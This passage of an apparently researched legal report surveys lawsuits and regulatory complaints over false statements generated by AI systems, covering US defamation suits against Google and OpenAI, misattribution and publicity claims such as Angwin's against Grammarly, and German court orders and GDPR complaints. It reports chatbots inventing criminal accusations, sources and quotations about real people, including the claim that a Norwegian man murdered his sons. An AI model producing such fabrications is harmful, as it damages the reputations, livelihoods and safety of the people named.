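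In Keene's case, the later output more closely matches what he had complained about. He says he complained to Google on 27 May 2025, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. On 14 October 2026 he filed an amended complaint with newer examples. One, from June 2026, repeats the claim that he is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina, nearly a year after he complained about it. This comes from Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a small site's account of the court file. If Keene can prove it, Google would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect that particular falsehood. The site reports that the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice.

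His other new examples are weaker. Overviews in September 2026 called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and mentioned a ten-year sentence for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he was never a kingpin and never faced a weapons charge. But he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and received ten years, so Google can argue that these statements are substantially true. The overviews also suggest that Google's answers about him had changed since 2025, perhaps because of his complaints. The apologies can help Keene because they show that Google knew the original statements were false, but they can also help Google, because a company that admits an error and tries unsuccessfully to correct it looks less reckless than one that ignores the complaint.

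Starbuck also offers as evidence a response in which, he says, Google's AI described itself as having a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google says his prompts produced this response. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not dismiss it before discovery because she could not rule out that the AI can examine its own design and report on it accurately.

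That possibility is remote, given what is known about language models. Models learn to write from text that includes many accusations of political bias, and a leading question can easily prompt a model to produce one. Training does not give a model a record of its developer's motives. Internal documents or testimony from Google's staff would be far better evidence of a deliberate design, if there was one.

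Adams also mentions the allegedly invented sources as possible support for actual malice, and cites decisions about fabricated stories. The comparison with these older cases is imperfect because a reporter who invents a source knows it is invented, whereas nobody at the developer may know when a model invents one. Invented sources show that the output was unreliable, and after enough complaints they might show that the company was reckless to leave the model running, but by themselves they are weak evidence of what any person believed.

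### Lost contracts and presumed damage

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the clearest evidence of financial loss. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River alleges that Google's AI Overview cited many sources for the claim and that none of them contained it.

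The company sued in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract that month, even after the chief executive had explained that the reports were false. No other plaintiff discussed here has linked a particular reader to a particular sum. The account also shows that a personal denial may not undo the damage.

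Wolf River's total is less certain. In a letter served with the suit, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Less than three months later, its estimate of total damages had risen to between $110 million and $210 million. These are Wolf River's own figures, and it will have to separate the effect of Google's statements from anything else that may have reduced its sales.

Volokh considers Wolf River's suit against Google much stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. If the court agrees that Wolf River is a private plaintiff, the company will not have to prove actual malice, and the difficult question of what particular Google employees knew will matter less. Wolf River would still need to show that Google was negligent, which would probably require evidence about how Google tested its overviews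 and what safeguards were available. No US court has yet said what reasonable care means for a language model.

The only ruling reported so far in the case is about which court should hear it. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court in June 2025, 87 days after receiving the letter that mentioned $24.7 million. The deadline was 30 days. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts.

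Starbuck bases his claim of damage on distress. He says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit, and that the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk made this fear worse. He has also received death threats. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applied and required proof of damage. Tennessee does not presume damage, but its courts accept humiliation or emotional distress as damage without requiring financial loss. The allegations were sufficient under both states' laws, so Adams did not need to choose between them.

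Delaware, by contrast, recognises defamation per se, under which a plaintiff need not prove a specific financial loss for certain categories of accusation. Keene relies on the same doctrine in Illinois. It helps people defamed by chatbots, who will rarely learn that an employer or client read an answer and chose somebody else. But when damage is presumed, there is no obvious way to calculate the award. Keene seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint and at least "$250.000.000" later in it, without explaining the difference. If the second figure means $250 million, it is a hundred times the first.

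### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. The same rule protects a search engine that displays a defamatory web page. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the dispute is over whether an AI company is responsible in that sense for what its model writes.

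Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of Starbuck's case. Their argument rests on the statute's wording. The developer's system composes the answer to a user's question, so the developer is at least partly responsible for creating it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, an expert on tort law, agrees that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, although he thinks their prospects are in some ways less grim than Volokh does.

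A developer could argue that its model draws only on text that other people wrote and condenses it, much as search engines have for years shown an extract under a link. This defence is plausible when the model accurately repeats someone else's false claim, because the developer has added little and the victim can still sue the original author.

The existing suits do not fit that description, because the harmful part of each statement seems to have originated with the model. Nobody else had written that Walters embezzled money, and no cited page reported a suit by Minnesota's attorney general against Wolf River. In Battle's case, other people had written both halves of the answer, but Bing's software joined them into a false statement about one man. Grybniak's main allegation is that the chatbots added a court finding to the SEC's accusations. Immunity is therefore harder to justify for invented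 accusations than for almost any other kind of AI output.

The question was unsettled for generative AI when Brown and Hummel wrote in January 2024, and none of the rulings described here settles it. When Google asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit, it disputed only damage, publication and actual malice, and did not rely on Section 230.

### Where the suits stand

Two of the disputes left the courts before any judge ruled on whether the statements were defamatory. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over chatbot statements that he had taken part in the Capitol attack. They settled in August, and he went on to advise the company on political bias in AI. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a federal court in Maryland sent the parties to private arbitration in October 2024, and no result has become public. Grybniak's suits, filed in 2026, have produced no reported ruling.

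The next table compares the other four. Except in *Walters*, the entries for notice, readers and damage are the plaintiffs' allegations.

| Suit | Notice to the company | Readers | Damage | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | None before he sued | One journalist, who did not believe it | None shown | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Posts on X in 2023 and 2024, two legal notices in 2025 | Two strangers, his children and colleagues, and 2.8 million users by the AI's own count | Emotional distress | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
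| *Keene v. Google* | Three complaints in 2025 | Relatives, friends and acquaintances | Presumed, with no fixed sum | Allowed to continue in part, September 2026; amended in October |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Less important if the company is a private plaintiff | Customers who cancelled | $24.7 million for 2024 | Returned to state court, January 2026 |

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have awarded damages for a defamatory statement generated by an AI system. *Walters* is the only one of these suits to have reached a judgment on the evidence, and OpenAI won it sixteen months after failing to have it dismissed. Starbuck and Keene have now made it past the dismissal stage, as Walters did in January 2024. To do better than he did, they will need Google's internal records to show who read the statements and which employees knew they were false.

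## Legal claims when a false attribution does not defame

A professor asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a paper of theirs that did not exist. They could not have sued for defamation, as Starbuck and Keene did, because the paper sounded respectable. Most invented citations probably sound respectable too, and a person who objects to such a credit needs a claim that protects control over a name or over words.

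How well the alternatives to a defamation claim work depends on what the person's name is attached to. Hodges and Moore's names appeared in a citation. Rosenbaum's book contained two invented quotations attributed to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. The company behind the writing assistant Grammarly used AI to generate editing advice and sold it under the name of the investigative journalist Julia Angwin without asking her.

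### Quotations that change a speaker's meaning

An invented quotation can support a defamation suit even if it doesn't accuse the speaker of anything. The leading US decision is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freud's theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a long, unflattering article that quoted him extensively. Masson sued over six passages, none of which matched the tapes word for word. Malcolm said she had also taken notes of unrecorded conversations, which Masson denied.

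The Court described two ways in which an invented quotation can injure someone. It can attribute a false statement of fact to the speaker, as when a newspaper has an official admit to a criminal conviction he does not have. It can also suggest an ugly trait or an attitude the speaker does not hold, even if the words are true. For example, a quotation in which Masson predicted that others would call him the greatest analyst who ever lived might embarrass him whether or not he deserved the title. The Court added that people readily believe unflattering things a person says about himself, so an invented confession may do more damage than the same criticism from an enemy.

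Masson argued that any change beyond correcting grammar made a quotation false. The Court disagreed, because reporters often reconstruct speech from notes and tidy up rambling answers. It also rejected the appeal court's rule, which protected any "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words, not the writer's interpretation of them. The Court's own test was whether the alteration causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The table shows how that test applied to four of the passages.

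| What the article had Masson say | Closest words on the tapes | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior Freudians treated him "like an intellectual gigolo" | He was "a private asset but a public liability", too junior for them to be seen with | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was priceless; elsewhere, he and a colleague would have "great parties" in the house | Yes |
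| He took a new middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | No analyst in the country would say a word in favour of his book | Yes |

Masson still lost because, as a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice. At the second of two trials, the jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but found no recklessness, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

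Lee McIntyre would fail the test of meaning, since he said that the words Rosenbaum's book gave him matched his own ideas. Barrett would probably pass it, because the book has her contradict her own theory, and psychologists who believed the quotations might think less of her. She would have more difficulty proving fault. Malcolm could compare her draft with the tapes, whereas someone who mistakes a chatbot's paraphrase for the original, as Benj Edwards did at Ars Technica, believes the quotation is real. If Barrett counts as a public figure, she would need evidence of more than carelessness, namely that the writer had serious doubts about the quotations and printed them anyway. If she is not a public figure, the writer's failure to compare a quotation with the book it supposedly comes from is good evidence of negligence.

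The test also assumes there was an original statement. The podcaster quoted on "immersive knowledge" had made no such remark, so there is nothing to compare with the invented words, and a court would presumably ask directly whether the attribution harmed the podcaster. The same reasoning might apply when an invented study is cited for a claim that its supposed author rejects, as happened to the lung specialist Harold Farber. It does not help Hodges and Moore, because nobody would think less of them for having written the paper.

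Many US states also recognise "false light", a claim over a false portrayal that need not be defamatory. But the portrayal must be highly offensive to a reasonable person and must reach a wide audience. A false attribution of an ordinary e-learning paper, made in a private email, meets neither condition.

### A right not to be named as author

British law comes closer to covering the wrong that Hodges and Moore suffered. Section 84 of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives a person the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as author. The section does not require harm to reputation, and it covers implied as well as express statements of authorship. Open Rights Group's *Moral rights* traces the right to a "tort of misattribution" in the Copyright Act 1956.

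The section clearly covers whole books and articles. Anyone who issues copies to the public with a false author's name on them infringes the right, even if they believe the name is correct. Someone who communicates the work to the public as that person's, for example by putting it online, infringes only if they know or have reason to believe that the attribution is false. The same condition applies to a business that deals in copies, so a complaint can matter legally. A bookseller in Britain that received a complaint like Jane Friedman's and kept selling the book could hardly claim it had no reason to doubt the attribution.

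Section 86 of the Act extends the right for 20 years after death. If a British journal had published the articles credited to the two dead professors whom Spinellis identified, their estates could have objected.

A bare reference to a paper that does not exist is a much harder case. The section protects people against false credit for a "work", and the main form of infringement is to issue copies of that work "in or on which there is a false attribution". When nobody has written the paper, there are no copies to issue. Hodges and Moore could try three ways round this, and none looks promising:

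- They could say that the work is the document containing the reference. But that document names its own authors, perhaps quite correctly.
- They could say that the work is the reference itself. But the reference does not claim that they wrote the reference, and courts have usually considered a title too short to be a literary work.
- They could rely on subsection (4), which covers other "material containing a false attribution". But the material has to be connected with issuing, performing or communicating a falsely credited work. An advertisement for a fake Friedman book would qualify. A footnote to a book that nobody has written would not.

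The last difficulty probably also defeats a claim over a real paper cited with the wrong authors. The copies in circulation carry the right names, and the person who miscites the paper is not distributing copies.

Barrett would also have trouble, because one or two invented sentences may be too short to count as a work. An invented interview of several pages is more likely to qualify. Angwin's claim would depend largely on whether a set of AI comments is a literary work and whether sending each subscriber a different set puts any of them before the public.

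Australia's Copyright Act 1968 also includes a right against false attribution, but in its current form the right seems to belong to a work's author when someone else is credited. That would not help Lisa Burton Crawford, because nobody wrote the two books that Deloitte's report credited to her.

US copyright law offers even less. As McMahon (2025) explains in *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, a claimant has to own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original elements of the work. Hodges and Moore own no copyright in a paper that does not exist, and whoever cited it copied nothing of theirs. A separate federal provision lets artists object when somebody puts their name on a work they did not create, but it covers only visual art, such as paintings and sculpture.

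### Names that help to sell a product

Grammarly launched its "Expert Review" tool in 2025. Paying users pasted in text and received AI-generated comments "inspired" by named experts, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*. The experts ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics. Some were dead, and none appears to have given permission. Schneider writes in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that users paid $12 a month and that the experts included dozens of working journalists.

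Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly's "Expert Review" feature included her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026). On 11 March 2026 she filed a proposed class action in New York against Superhuman, the company that owns Grammarly. *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026) quotes her as saying that the edits presented as hers were "making the sentences worse, more complex".

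Superhuman disabled the tool the same day. It admitted that it "fell short", according to The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit*, but did not admit breaking the law. *A writer is suing Grammarly* reproduces its chief executive's statement to The Atlantic that the claims are "without merit". The case is before Judge John Koeltl, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), and he appears to have made no reported ruling on the claims as of early December 2026.

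Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent* (2026) describes a suit brought under New York and California law on behalf of hundreds of writers and other professionals. The New York claims rest on sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. These sections are New York's version of the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Angwin seeks more than $5 million for the class, but the figure is a poor guide to what the claims are worth because $5 million is the usual minimum for bringing a class action of this kind in federal court.

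The right of publicity fits Angwin's case because she does not have to prove that anyone was deceived or that her reputation suffered. Subscribers may have understood from the word "inspired" that she had not read their drafts, but she still had not consented to the use of her name. Excellent advice under her name would have infringed the right just as the bad advice did, though the bad advice makes her objection easier to explain.

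Schneider sees the central question as where informational use of a person's expertise ends and commercial use begins. A chatbot may tell a user what Stephen King thinks of adverbs, just as a book review may. Superhuman could argue that its tool only applied views the experts had already published, but the names seem to have been part of what the company was selling, since without them Expert Review would have been much like any other grammar checker.

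Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, brought a similar claim against the company Lovo, accusing it of using AI to make and sell copies of their voices. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let their claims under the state's publicity law proceed despite Lovo's motion to dismiss (Oetken, 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*).

Hodges and Moore have a weaker claim. Their names appeared in the output of a chatbot whose developer sells subscriptions, but nobody subscribes to read those names. New York courts generally treat a fleeting mention of this kind as incidental and outside the statute. The statute also doesn't cover news reports or most books, so Barrett has little basis for a claim. The claim is much stronger against people who use a name on purpose. Whoever sold books as Jane Friedman used her name to attract buyers. If Spinellis is right that the journal used famous affiliations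 to attract paying authors, it used his name as advertising. However, such a publisher may be hard to find and to collect money from.

### Invented articles under a publisher's name

Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes and The Guardian, have sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in the same New York court. Most of the case concerns copying, but part of it concerns fabrication. Cohere's Command models can retrieve documents before they answer. The publishers allege that when a user turns retrieval off and asks for a particular article, the model often makes up the whole text and presents it under the real publisher's name.

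The plaintiffs suing Cohere rely on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which prohibits false designation of origin. A claimant must show that it has a valid trademark and that the defendant used it in commerce without consent, in a way likely to confuse consumers about where a product came from. Cohere asked the court to dismiss this part of the case, and Judge McMahon refused on 13 November 2025.

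Cohere argued that it had not used the trademarks in trade, because customers pay for access to a model rather than for any particular answer. Judge McMahon replied that Cohere showed the trademarks to people on a free trial, which exists to win paying customers. Cohere also objected that the publishers had not found any confused readers, because their examples came from their own investigators. McMahon did not require evidence of actual confusion at this stage. The names Cohere displayed were identical to the real trademarks, and since the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies, a reader could easily suppose that Cohere had one too.

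Cohere argued that it used the names only to identify what the user had asked for. The publishers answered that, on this logic, anyone could put Chanel's name on a handbag that Chanel did not make. Judge McMahon agreed with the publishers and called their case "a classic passing-off claim". She left the final decision on Cohere's defence for later because she was ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

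McMahon also had to consider *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision that prevents someone from using the Lanham Act merely because a defendant has presented their creative work as its own. She held that *Dastar* does not protect a defendant who puts somebody else's name on its own product. If a reference attaches the wrong names to a real paper, *Dastar* will probably be an obstacle for the real authors, but the people wrongly credited may at least have an argument.

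Reference publishers are trying the same theory. According to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II*, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in 2025 and OpenAI about six months later. The OpenAI suit alleges that ChatGPT displays hallucinations alongside the publishers' trademarks.

An individual would first have to show that their name works as a trademark, meaning that the public takes it to identify who supplies a product. Friedman, who sells books and advice on publishing and was trying to register her name, might be able to show this, but most academics sell nothing under their names. *Lehrman v. Lovo* is also discouraging because Oetken rejected the voice actors' trademark theory, as *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) explains. The ruling may not settle the question for authors, though, since a name printed above an article identifies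 its source more directly than a voice does.

Another problem for Hodges and Moore is that the chatbot produced only a reference, while Cohere's model allegedly produced articles. If the professor had asked a chatbot for the text of the missing paper and received several pages under Hodges and Moore's names, their position would look more like the publishers', though they would still need a trademark.

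### Personality rights in Germany

German courts have dealt with invented interviews and quotations for more than sixty years. They apply a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of one's personality.

In April 1961 an illustrated weekly ran a front-page interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. A freelance journalist had invented the whole conversation, including details of her private life, and the magazine had not checked that it took place. She won DM 15,000. The German Civil Code allowed money for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for it, and none did here, so the publisher complained that the judges had made up the remedy. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the award in *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973), reasoning that judges may develop the law where the written rules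 fall short of the constitution's values. The civil courts had required a substantial injury and sufficiently blameworthy conduct, and a magazine that invades someone's privacy to sell copies meets both conditions.

Soraya's interview was intrusive, so the case of Erhard Eppler, a Social Democratic politician, is closer to that of a scholar with an unwanted but respectable citation. In 1976 his Christian Democratic opponents circulated a model speech which claimed that he wanted to test the economy's resilience. He denied ever saying so. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980), the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the remark was not dishonourable, but held that an invented statement can still infringe the right of personality if it impairs the person's "self-defined social image". The person decides what that image is, and a court may not substitute its own view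 of him or the public's.

Eppler lost anyway, because he had the burden of proof and the lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark. The judges did not think this unfair, since his opponents had to specify when, how and to whom he had said it. That duty could be very useful to people misquoted by a chatbot. McIntyre could not be certain that he had never used the words credited to him, but a publisher that took them from an AI tool would struggle to specify when he had said them or to whom.

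On the same day, the court decided a complaint by the novelist Heinrich Böll. After terrorists murdered a senior Berlin judge in 1974, a television commentator claimed that Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap" and had seen in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage". Germany's highest civil court accepted that the first quotation was wrong but treated the second as accurate, because an average listener could have understood Böll's ambiguous speech that way. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980) set that judgment aside, holding that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, since quoting correctly is no great burden, and that a critic who offers an interpretation must say so.

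Eleven years later, the US Supreme Court rejected the same defence of reasonable interpretation in *Masson*. Both courts observed that a false quotation makes people testify against themselves, but they differ on what counts as an injury. In the United States, Barrett would have to show that the change of meaning damaged her reputation. Under the German decisions, she might only have to show that the book attributes to her a view she rejects. Angwin could also argue that she, not a software company, decides what advice she gives.

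Even this right has limits for Hodges and Moore, who would have to explain how a paper on their own subject, in a journal where Moore has published, distorts how they present themselves. Farber could do so easily. A German court might order someone to stop repeating such a citation, which is the sort of relief Eppler wanted, but the conditions for monetary compensation would usually rule out an award over one careless footnote.

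The best-known German dispute over AI-generated words ended without a court ruling on them. In April 2023 the magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised the "first interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher since his brain injury in 2013, and revealed only at the end that AI had generated it. The publisher, Funke, apologised and dismissed the editor. The family received €200,000 in compensation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Schumacher's family win compensation for AI interview* (2024). Jedikovska's *German magazine in £170k payout over AI-generated Schumacher interview* reports that the family settled after threatening legal action, and that the details emerged only when the editor challenged her dismissal in a Munich labour court.

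Soraya's DM 15,000 converts to about €7,700, before adjusting for inflation. The difference between that sum and the Schumacher settlement is a poor guide to what a court would award today, because a settlement also pays for an end to the dispute. Funke and the family had discussed a lower payment in return for an end to the magazine's coverage of Schumacher. Funke was also in an unusually weak legal position, because the magazine knew the interview was artificial when it put it on the cover. A journalist who mistakes a chatbot's summary for a real quotation is less blameworthy, and the person misquoted might get a court order against repeating the quotation but no money.

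## Courts and data-protection authorities outside the United States

Michael Schumacher's family settled before any court had to decide who is responsible for AI-generated words. In two later cases about false statements, German courts held the AI company responsible in preliminary proceedings. A German court can order someone to stop repeating a falsehood without finding anyone at fault, so neither claimant had to prove what the company's staff knew, which is the hardest thing to prove in the American suits.

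### The Munich order against Google

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop linking two publishers to scams (*Final Judgment*, 2026). One runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On 20 January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the shop's name. That search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, accused it of changing its name to avoid identification, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a different text with a new accusation that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls they could not remember.

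Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned another company and did not mention either publisher. The software had apparently combined information about businesses with similar names, much as Bing did with two men called Battle.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews eventually changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

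Google argued that this change made an order unnecessary. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and its algorithms might produce the accusations again. The second reason applies to most generated answers, since a false statement that disappears from one answer may return in a later one.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

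German law distinguishes someone who makes an unlawful statement from someone who only helps spread it. Search engines normally belong to the second group. Germany's highest civil court held in 2018 that a search engine does not have to act until it receives specific notice of an obvious violation, because people need search engines to use the internet and the operators cannot check every page they list. Google claimed the same protection for its overviews.

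The Munich judges refused, partly because of how the software wrote the overviews. It had answered the user's question, sorted the accusations under headings and added advice, all in its own words. Above all, it had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with the other company. Google could have found such errors by comparing the overview with the linked pages, without contacting the people who wrote them. The judges added that people can use the internet well without AI Overviews.

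They also rejected a comparison with autocomplete. A suggested search term invites a question, whereas an overview answers one.

The judges' most persuasive argument is that if the accusation counted as other people's content, nobody would have been responsible for a statement that the software invented. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites, which never made the accusation, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. For the same reason, Google could not use the exemptions in the EU's Digital Services Act for companies that carry or list other people's material. The judges also considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint. Google would have lost under that rule too, because it had received the complaint and had not compared the overview with the sources.

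Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability anything but.

### Why the source links did not excuse Google

Google argued that users could see from the links that the overview summarised other websites, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check the sources, but held that a person who makes a false statement is not generally excused just because further research would refute it.

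The judges relied on earlier cases about people who read only the front page of a magazine. Under those cases, a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even when the article inside gives a different account. The AI Overviews also contained complete statements, and the judges found nothing in them to suggest that they might be unreliable. They added that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

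Checking the link might not have helped these publishers, because it led to a real law firm's warning about a company with a similar name. A reader might have concluded that the two companies were the same.

The judges found that the text contained no hint that it might be unreliable. If Google placed a prominent warning beside an answer, another court might decide that readers understand the answer differently, but the judges' other reasons for treating it as Google's own would still apply.

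### Which accusations the order covers

The court considered each accusation separately. Whoever made a factual claim that could seriously damage a reputation had to show it was true. Google offered critical customer reviews as evidence, but the judges said anonymous reviews did not prove the allegations in them.

| Claim about the publishers | How the court treated it | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|
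| They are known for scams or dubious practices | An opinion based on a false fact | Yes |
| They are connected with certain other companies | A factual claim that the publishers had shown to be untrue | Yes |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | An opinion with no factual basis | Yes |
| They ignore enquiries, change names and demand payment twice | Damaging factual claims that Google could not prove | Yes |
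| They work with a particular debt collector | A factual claim that was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and that the publishers had not disproved | No |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | A claim that the judges did not find in the overviews | No |

The last refusal looks like a mistake. The official German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces the first overview, which ends by describing a known scheme that collects debts and uses dubious methods to sell subscriptions.

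The debt-collector claim is the closest comparison to falsely crediting someone with a respectable invented paper. The person credited would probably have to show that the credit was false, which is usually possible with the journal's archive and a sworn statement. They would also have to meet the test from Eppler's case.

The judges gave Google's "opinions" little protection because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's convictions. Volokh takes the opposite view of AI output in the United States.

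Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, which is not limited to Germany and awards no damages. Because the proceedings were preliminary, the publishers only had to make their case credible, which they did partly with an affidavit. A full trial could still end differently. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026). It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

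### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of how people read AI Overviews. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that the overviews listed cheap imitations of its scents under its trademarks. The court dismissed the application, holding that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect the search engine to create its own content.

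In *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content*, The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling, and describes it as limiting Google to the indirect liability of an ordinary search engine. The Berlin judges did not go that far. The perfume company had expressly said that its case did not concern a failure to act after a complaint. The question was whether Google had "used" the trademarks in its own commercial communication, a narrower test than whether it made a statement.

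The Berlin court's reasoning also applies poorly to invented claims, because the judges assumed that an overview's content depends entirely on what other people have published. That may be true of a list of imitation perfumes, but no website had published the accusation against the Munich publishers. An appeal court could therefore uphold both results, though it would have to choose between the two accounts of what users understand.

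### The Hamburg order over Grok

The earlier German order concerned a public post. On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a German campaign group, with the claim that a large share of its money came from the federal government. Grok cited only a television news programme and unspecified parliamentary reports.

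Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September, the judges prohibited the claim without a hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). The published decision omits the company's name, but Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identifies it as xAI.

The judges held that xAI had at least adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on an account it operated. They also rejected the idea that readers discount a statement because a machine wrote it. The judges expected users to give Grok's answers particular weight because those answers are presented as based on facts. The Georgia court in *Walters* relied on OpenAI's warnings to reach the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT.

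A claim about public funding is much milder than an accusation of fraud, but the judges considered it damaging in context, so xAI had to show that it was true. The company had a chance to respond but offered nothing on this point. The order gives future claimants only modest support, because its reasoning is barely a page long and a company that contested the facts might do better.

### The right to accurate data

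The Munich judges did not apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it protects people, not companies. An individual can rely on both the GDPR and the right of personality. Norway and a few other countries outside the EU also apply the GDPR.

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person, true or false. Article 5(1)(d) requires such data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for its purposes. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

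The GDPR's accuracy requirement does not depend on harm to reputation or on whether another person has read the statement. A false claim that Ben Williamson wrote an article is inaccurate information about him even if the article sounds excellent. The GDPR therefore seems to cover false credits that defamation law leaves out because they do not damage the person's reputation.

### The complaints against OpenAI

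The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the accuracy rule in two complaints. The first, in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. No outcome appears to be public.

The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen of Trondheim, Norway, who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond in December 2020. According to Fortune, it added that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them, and that he had tried to kill a third son. All of this was invented, but the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that, according to Holmen, ChatGPT got the age gap between his sons roughly right. That could be chance, but accurate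 details make an invented story more believable to people who know the family.

Holmen found the answer himself, and nobody else is known to have received it, so a US defamation suit would probably fail for lack of publication.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025) went to Norway's data-protection authority on 20 March 2025. It asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to impose a fine. OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. The current version searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer.

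Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken the lead on Holmen's complaint. Going to an authority saves Holmen the cost and risk of a lawsuit, but noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, after 20 months. By comparison, the Hamburg court issued its order about seven weeks after Grok's post, and the Munich court did so less than four months after the publishers' warning letter.

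### Whether the model itself holds the false statement

Holmen and OpenAI would probably agree that the answer was wrong. It is harder to say what OpenAI has to correct now that ChatGPT has stopped giving that answer. According to Dawn, noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system.

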